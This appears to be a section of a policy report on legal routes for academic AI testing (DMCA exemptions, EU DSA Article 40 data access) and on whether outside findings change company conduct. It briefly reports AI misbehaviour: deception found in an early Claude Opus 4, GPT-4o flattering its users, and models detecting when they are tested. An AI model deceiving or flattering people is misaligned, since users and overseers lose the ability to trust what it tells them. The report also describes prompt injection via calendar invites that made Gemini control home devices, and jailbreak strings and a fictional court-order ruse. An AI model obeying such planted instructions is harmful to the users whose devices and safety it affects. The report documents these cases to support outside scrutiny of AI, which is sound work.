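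*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) mentions exemption classes on captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair. The list is incomplete, so anyone who wants to comment on AI testing should check the full notice for a class that covers it. Supporters of any such class would need better evidence than they had in 2024. The most useful evidence would be dated records of projects that researchers changed or dropped because of section 1201, rather than because they feared losing an account.

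The Office also intends to recommend renewing nearly all the existing exemptions, including the one for good-faith security research. That exemption may cover academics who find a conventional security flaw in an AI product, but not those studying bias.

Another exemption helps universities that train their own models. It lets academic researchers break digital locks on books and films to analyse them by computer. The Association of Research Libraries (ARL, 2026) reports that the Office intends to recommend renewing it. Gayed quotes the Office as confirming that this exemption permits compiling "AI model training data sets". A university could use it to build a collection for an experiment on how training data affects a model, if the project met the exemption's other conditions.

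Even a successful petition gives limited protection. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*, an exemption lifts the ban on breaking a digital lock but not the separate ban on distributing tools for doing so. This could stop a team from sharing the software others need to repeat its work. Opponents can also force an existing exemption back through the full process, as medical device makers did in 2026 with the exemption for repairing their products.

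### Europe's right to data

None of the protections described so far would require a developer to hand over anything. Illinois's audit law and the EU's Code of Practice give access to outsiders the developer has chosen. By contrast, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets independent researchers request private data, and a company can't simply refuse.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks of the service, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

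A vetted researcher can ask for non-public data to study "systemic risks" in the EU or to judge whether a company's measures against them work. These risks include illegal content and harm to elections, media pluralism, public health or children. To qualify, researchers have to:

- belong to a university or another research organisation;
- be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work;
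- be able to keep the data secure and protect personal information;
- show that they need the data and aren't asking for more than the research requires;
- commit to publishing their results free of charge.

A professor with a grant from OpenAI would have to disclose it, and the regulator might decide that the professor wasn't independent enough.

Researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, which for OpenAI is Ireland. They can also apply through their own country's regulator, which sends its initial assessment to the Irish regulator for a decision. If the Irish regulator approves the application, it sends OpenAI a formal request with a deadline.

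OpenAI then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if providing access would significantly weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it has to suggest another way to meet the researchers' needs, such as different data or a more secure form of access. The regulator has another 15 days to decide.

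Article 40 also gives researchers and non-profit organisations access, without full vetting, to data that is already public on a service. This is valuable on a social network, where millions of posts are public, but ChatGPT conversations are private, so researchers will have much less to collect. Adverts may be a useful exception. OpenAI announced in 2026 that companies could place them in ChatGPT across Europe, and the Act requires OpenAI to publish a searchable record of them.

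### An example request

The non-profit research group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites. A university team could ask a similar question about ChatGPT.

Suppose political scientists and computer scientists in Estonia want to know whether ChatGPT's search answers about elections rely on news outlets less often in Estonian than in German. They could send test questions themselves, but they wouldn't know what real users ask or which links they follow. The team therefore requests a random sample of election-related searches from the four weeks before a vote. For each search, it asks for:

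- the date, language and general topic;
- the websites that ChatGPT retrieved;
- the websites it cited, in order;
- whether the user followed a link.

It doesn't ask for names, account numbers or the text of conversations, because it can answer the question without them.

The team also has to justify the size of the sample. Suppose that 20% of the German answers cite no news outlet, and the team wants to be able to detect a rate of 22% in Estonian. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each language needs about

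n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.20 × 0.80) + (0.22 × 0.78)] / (0.22 − 0.20)² ≈ 6,500

searches. A request for 13,000 records is easier to defend than one for every election search in Europe. If there weren't 6,500 such searches in Estonian, the team would have to settle for detecting a larger difference.

OpenAI might object that listing the websites ChatGPT retrieved but didn't cite would reveal how it ranks sources. The company could offer to group the websites into categories, such as newspapers, government sites and blogs, or to let the team analyse the full list on a secure computer. Categories would be enough to compare how often ChatGPT cites news in the two languages, but not to find out whether it overlooks a particular newspaper. The regulator would have to decide whether checking for individual newspapers was important enough to justify the secure computer.

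The team could also request the results of any tests OpenAI had run on changes meant to improve its answers about elections. Those results would help the team assess whether OpenAI's safeguards work, which is one of the purposes Article 40 allows.

A first request that stays within search is less likely to end in a dispute over the law's scope, because the Commission designated ChatGPT on the basis of its search function. Many conversations don't involve a search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI also has to assess. If regulators agree, researchers might be able to study emotional dependence on the chatbot, for instance.

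### Why Article 40 is unlikely to yield model weights

A team that wanted to train probes on ChatGPT's activations would have a much weaker case. It would first have to persuade the regulator that the weights count as data under Article 40, which is arguable, and that no smaller request would serve its purpose. Most questions about elections or media pluralism concern what ChatGPT shows to Europeans, and researchers can answer those more directly from search records than from weights.

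OpenAI would also have strong grounds to ask the regulator to change the request. Its model weights are among its most valuable trade secrets, and few university departments could promise to protect them from a determined government. OpenAI could offer search records or test results instead, and the regulator would probably accept them.

A more promising request might ask OpenAI to run a specified analysis and return only the result, as an enclave would. But OpenAI could reply that it doesn't have the data, because the result wouldn't exist until it ran the analysis. The Act gives regulators a stronger power than it gives researchers, because regulators can require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Academics who suspect a fault inside the model could take their evidence to the Commission and suggest what it should ask.

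## Does outside scrutiny change what companies do?

A company may do nothing even after researchers get data lawfully, test its model carefully and publish a damaging result. Some critics argue that such research can even help the companies it examines.

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) make this argument most fully in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*. They use "the Project of AI" to mean the effort by AI's developers and financiers to build lasting networks of wealth and power. A decoy is an activity that serves this project through misdirection. While critics study the technology, companies and investors secure the chips, data centres, capital and political influence that will matter longer. Some decoys are deliberate, but well-meaning critics also create them.

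| Decoy | What people discuss | What they overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | What AI is and what it can do | How a vague term attracts money to anything called AI |
| Inevitability | How to prepare for AI's future | Who chose that future and who pays for it |
| Disruption | Which jobs AI will change | Restructuring, offshoring and the concentration of power |
| Safety | Whether a system is reliable or dangerous | Whom the industry enriches and whom it harms |
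| Regulatory | Which rules the technology needs | How rules can protect the largest companies |

Most evaluation research fits Vertesi and colleagues' description of the safety decoy, work that treats safety as a matter of technical details and contexts of use and ignores the industry's power. A study of whether a chatbot helps with virology would fit, as would most white-box research on planted secrets. Checks on company conduct fit less well because they examine decisions as well as models, but they rarely reach the investors and cloud companies behind a developer. Vertesi and colleagues say they don't want to denigrate fellow researchers' work, but they write that "transparency into algorithmic tools is not where accountability lies". They would rather see research on AI's finances, infrastructure and supply chains, and they suggest stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on capital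 gains.

Vertesi and colleagues are right that a developer can gain too much power even if its model passes every test, and that no evaluation would reveal this. Their claim that evaluation helps developers gain that power has less support, because they don't trace any company's gain to a particular evaluation. Their theory is also hard to test, since they interpret both support for regulation and opposition to it as serving the companies' same project. The most testable part concerns funding. They observe that from 2023 many academics had to present their work as relevant to AI to win grants. If grants for testing models replaced grants for studying monopolies, evaluation would cause the harm they describe. But a computer scientist who stops testing models is unlikely to take up tax policy, and a university can also employ economists and lawyers to study the industry's finances.

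Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, point out that the companies that make and sell AI also help design its evaluations, which then serve both as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation. If an academic's test finds nothing wrong, a company may therefore use the result in its advertising. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators let companies carry on until someone proves that a system is dangerous, when companies should have to prove that it is safe. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary tests, but even if the law put the burden of proof on companies, someone independent would still have to check their proof.

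### Access without consequences

Access to a company's operations may not give evaluators reliable evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised outsiders this access. In the Hugging Face case, for example, the investigators had access to OpenAI's transcripts before they had a set complete enough to rely on.

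Access is also of limited use if a company hasn't made a claim precise enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or disprove, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may show only that a model learned during training to do well on them. An auditor therefore has to rely on judgement, and others can't learn much from that judgement unless they can see what it is based on.

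Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. If it succeeds, the public will get better information, but oversight also requires consequences when evaluators find a problem. An evaluator who can only publish has influence if readers can hurt the company or if its managers already want to know about problems.

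Evaluators who hope to be invited back or hired may also withhold criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, says that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence rules don't cover recent employment or pending job offers, and can't address the use of future access to influence a current evaluation. Academics who test public products at least don't depend on a company's invitation.

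### What happened after researchers named three companies

The best-known evidence that publicity works comes from face-analysis software and predates today's chatbots by years. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers shared the results with the companies, then published them in early 2018, naming the companies.

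For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 to measure what had changed since the first audit. They also tested two products that the first audit hadn't covered, from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
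| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit's publication. Their improvement alone doesn't prove that publicity caused it, since the technology was improving anyway. The usual way to allow for this is to subtract the change at the companies that nobody named:

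effect of naming = (change at named companies) − (change at unnamed companies).

Raji and Buolamwini couldn't calculate how much the error had changed at Amazon and Kairos, the two unnamed companies, because nobody had run the test on them in 2017. The average error at the named companies fell by 22.5 percentage points, from 30.0% to 7.5%. Amazon and Kairos averaged 26.9% in 2018. If they had improved just as much, they would have started at about 49%, which is no better than guessing at random. The named companies therefore probably improved more than the other two.

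The two groups of companies may have differed in other ways, though. Microsoft and IBM had large research staffs and might have improved faster even without an audit. The researchers didn't choose the companies at random, and five is a very small sample. The products may also have improved more on photographs like those in the audit than on faces in general. A better study would test ten products, name a random five in its first report and test all ten again a year later. But customers of the other five would go without a warning for a year, which is an ethical problem.

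The second audit also showed why outsiders should check a company's fixes. IBM had tested its new version on a similar set of photographs and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. Differences in method may explain part of the gap, but a customer who had only IBM's figure would have trusted the product much more.

Amazon, by contrast, disputed the findings. Dozens of AI researchers publicly defended them and asked the company to stop selling the technology to police. Amazon suspended police use in June 2020, about 17 months after the audit was published, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd. Its short announcement didn't credit the audit. The research probably helped by giving campaigners strong evidence before the protests began, but it had not been enough on its own.

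### How often developers respond

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) is a much larger count for frontier AI, and its results are discouraging. It covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Stephen Casper, who also led the 2024 paper on black-box access, and three colleagues extracted 1,120 findings from these reports. They classified 211 as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

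Of these, 179 met the team's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 (86%), the team found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. Governments didn't do much better. The team documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

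The 86% figure measures public, attributed responses, so it is probably higher than the share of findings that companies ignored. Companies fix many security flaws without announcing it, partly to avoid helping attackers, and Amazon's suspension of police sales wouldn't have counted because the company didn't credit the audit. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be

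(25 + 77) / 179 ≈ 57%.

Nobody knows whether companies make half of their repairs in secret or almost none. When a company repairs a fault in secret, customers can't tell that the product is safe to rely on again. Researchers could find some of these repairs by repeating the original tests on later models, as Raji and Buolamwini did.

### Recent cases

Companies have acted quickly on some academic findings. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach hid instructions in Google Calendar invitations. When a user asked Google's Gemini assistant about the day's events, Gemini read the instructions and could follow them, for example by opening the windows of a connected home. The team reported the flaw to Google in February 2025 and published in August, by which time Google had added defences. Google told Wired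 that the research had led it to introduce them sooner. Google also had an obvious interest in fixing a flaw that let strangers control devices in its customers' homes.

A team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had less success with DeepSeek. In January 2025 they reported that the Chinese company's R1 model had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. DeepSeek didn't answer Wired's questions about its safety measures. Several governments soon banned DeepSeek's products from official devices, but mainly because of concerns about data security, not the weakness the test had found. Cisco also sells AI security products, so it gained from publicising the problem.

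A lawsuit seems to have affected when OpenAI introduced parental controls much more than earlier research on similar concerns did. In June 2025, Jared Moore of Stanford and colleagues reported that chatbots, including one running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could miss signs of suicidal thinking. Weeks later, journalists put one of the team's questions to ChatGPT and got a similarly poor answer. In August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The company described plans for parental controls the same day and introduced them about a month later, though it had probably started work on them before the lawsuit.

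Companies sometimes act only after users complain, even when researchers have already described the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that many complained, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. Researchers had described this tendency in language models by 2022, so OpenAI could have tested for it. OpenAI later admitted that its release process had no specific test for flattery, and that some expert testers had said beforehand that the model seemed slightly off.

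Specialists with early access can influence a model before customers see it. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, even inside the company, because the model deceived people too readily. Anthropic published this advice and said it had largely fixed the fault before release. But Anthropic's own staff were also working on the problem, so it isn't clear how much difference Apollo's warning made.

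Accidents may have more influence than any of these reports. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. Outside researchers can still help by establishing what happened, as METR did after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Reporting flaws to every company they affect

The Gemini researchers knew whom to tell, but many flaws affect several companies. In 2023, a team led by Carnegie Mellon researchers found strings of text that got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. The team warned the companies, which blocked those strings, but the method could still generate new ones. Developers the team hadn't contacted had to learn about the flaw from the news.

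Longpre and colleagues, who had earlier proposed the safe harbour, suggest a three-part system for such cases (*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, 2025). It borrows from computer security, where researchers have reported flaws in an organised way for decades.

Researchers would first fill in a standard report that identifies the system and version, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy it violates, and estimates how serious and how common it is. Flaws would include biased or dangerous answers as well as break-ins. The shared format would lead two researchers who found the same problem to describe it in comparable terms, and a developer could sort hundreds of reports without deciphering each one.

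Developers would also run disclosure programmes that accept all of these flaws and include a safe harbour. Finally, a coordination centre would pass each report to everyone who might need it, including other developers and companies that had built products on an affected model, and help them agree on when to publish. Suppose a student finds that a fictional court order makes a model give instructions for a poison. The student would send one report instead of searching for the right address at eight companies, and all eight could test their models before the details became public.

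The main danger is that people could use a shared report to carry out the attack it describes. A centre that held hundreds of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, and some recipients might leak them. The centre could reduce this risk by sending smaller developers a description of the flaw and giving the exact prompts only to developers with good security.

A standard report doesn't oblige anyone to act, but after an agreed period the centre could publish whether the company had fixed the flaw, disputed it or not replied. The Belfer Center team recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying repairs, modelled on those in industries such as transport and medicine. A public record would show how many of the flaws that received no response had been fixed without announcement, and would make it embarrassing for companies not to reply.

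### Five routes to a response

If private disclosure fails, researchers need someone else to put pressure on the company.

Publicity works best for faults that people can understand and check for themselves. Users could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, but few customers could assess a claim that a model detects when it is being tested without showing this in what it writes.

Regulators can act quickly when a company's product clearly causes harm. In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. Within days, the social network X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Outside researchers had published estimates of how many such images Grok was making, which gave regulators an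 idea of the scale. This was an unusually clear case. The Belfer Center counted only one binding action, which suggests that most findings don't lead to this kind of response.

Courts can force a company to hand over internal documents and pay damages, but usually only after someone has suffered harm. An academic study can help such a case by showing that the company should have known about a fault. A dated report to the developer may be more useful for this than a paper in a prestigious journal.

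Buyers can refuse products with known flaws. In May 2019, San Francisco banned its own departments from using face recognition, and supporters of the ban cited the technology's errors as well as its threat to civil rights. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which drew on 186 reports released by developers with their models, 183 later evaluations, and interviews with developers, found that developers often gave disclosures about social impact low priority unless these affected sales or regulatory compliance. If a hospital required a published bias test before buying a chatbot, that might therefore influence developers more than another paper about bias would.

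Employees have power because companies struggle to replace them. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. More than a thousand academics signed a letter supporting them, and Google announced in June that it wouldn't renew the contract. The academics added public support but no new finding, and the employees' protest was probably decisive. Amazon employees objected to police use of face recognition that same year, but the company didn't do what they wanted until much later.

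### When academic findings have had force

In the clearest successes, the face-analysis audits and the Gemini study, researchers named a particular product and gave its maker a result the company could reproduce. The DeepSeek result was just as specific but had less effect, so specificity alone isn't enough.

The company must also be able to fix the fault without spoiling the product. A face-analysis company could train on more varied photographs and sell a better product. But a finding that a chatbot encourages emotional dependence might require changes that make people use it less. Academics can expect more resistance in such cases, and may need a regulator or a court from the start.

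Findings have had more effect on companies when someone who could hurt the company cared about the same fault. Academics can choose to study questions that a regulator, court or buyer will have to answer, though they can't create a lawsuit or a protest themselves. Evidence that a company broke a specific promise in its safety framework could become especially effective as more laws require companies to follow their own frameworks.

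Someone also has to repeat the tests later. Raji and Buolamwini could show an effect because the first audit had left a fixed set of photographs, a clear measure and a baseline for the named companies. Many academics move on after publication because journals and hiring committees reward new results more than rechecking old ones. The 154 findings without a documented response would be a good place to start. Some of the models are no longer available, but a university group could rerun the tests on their successors, ask each developer what it had changed and publish the answers with the new scores.
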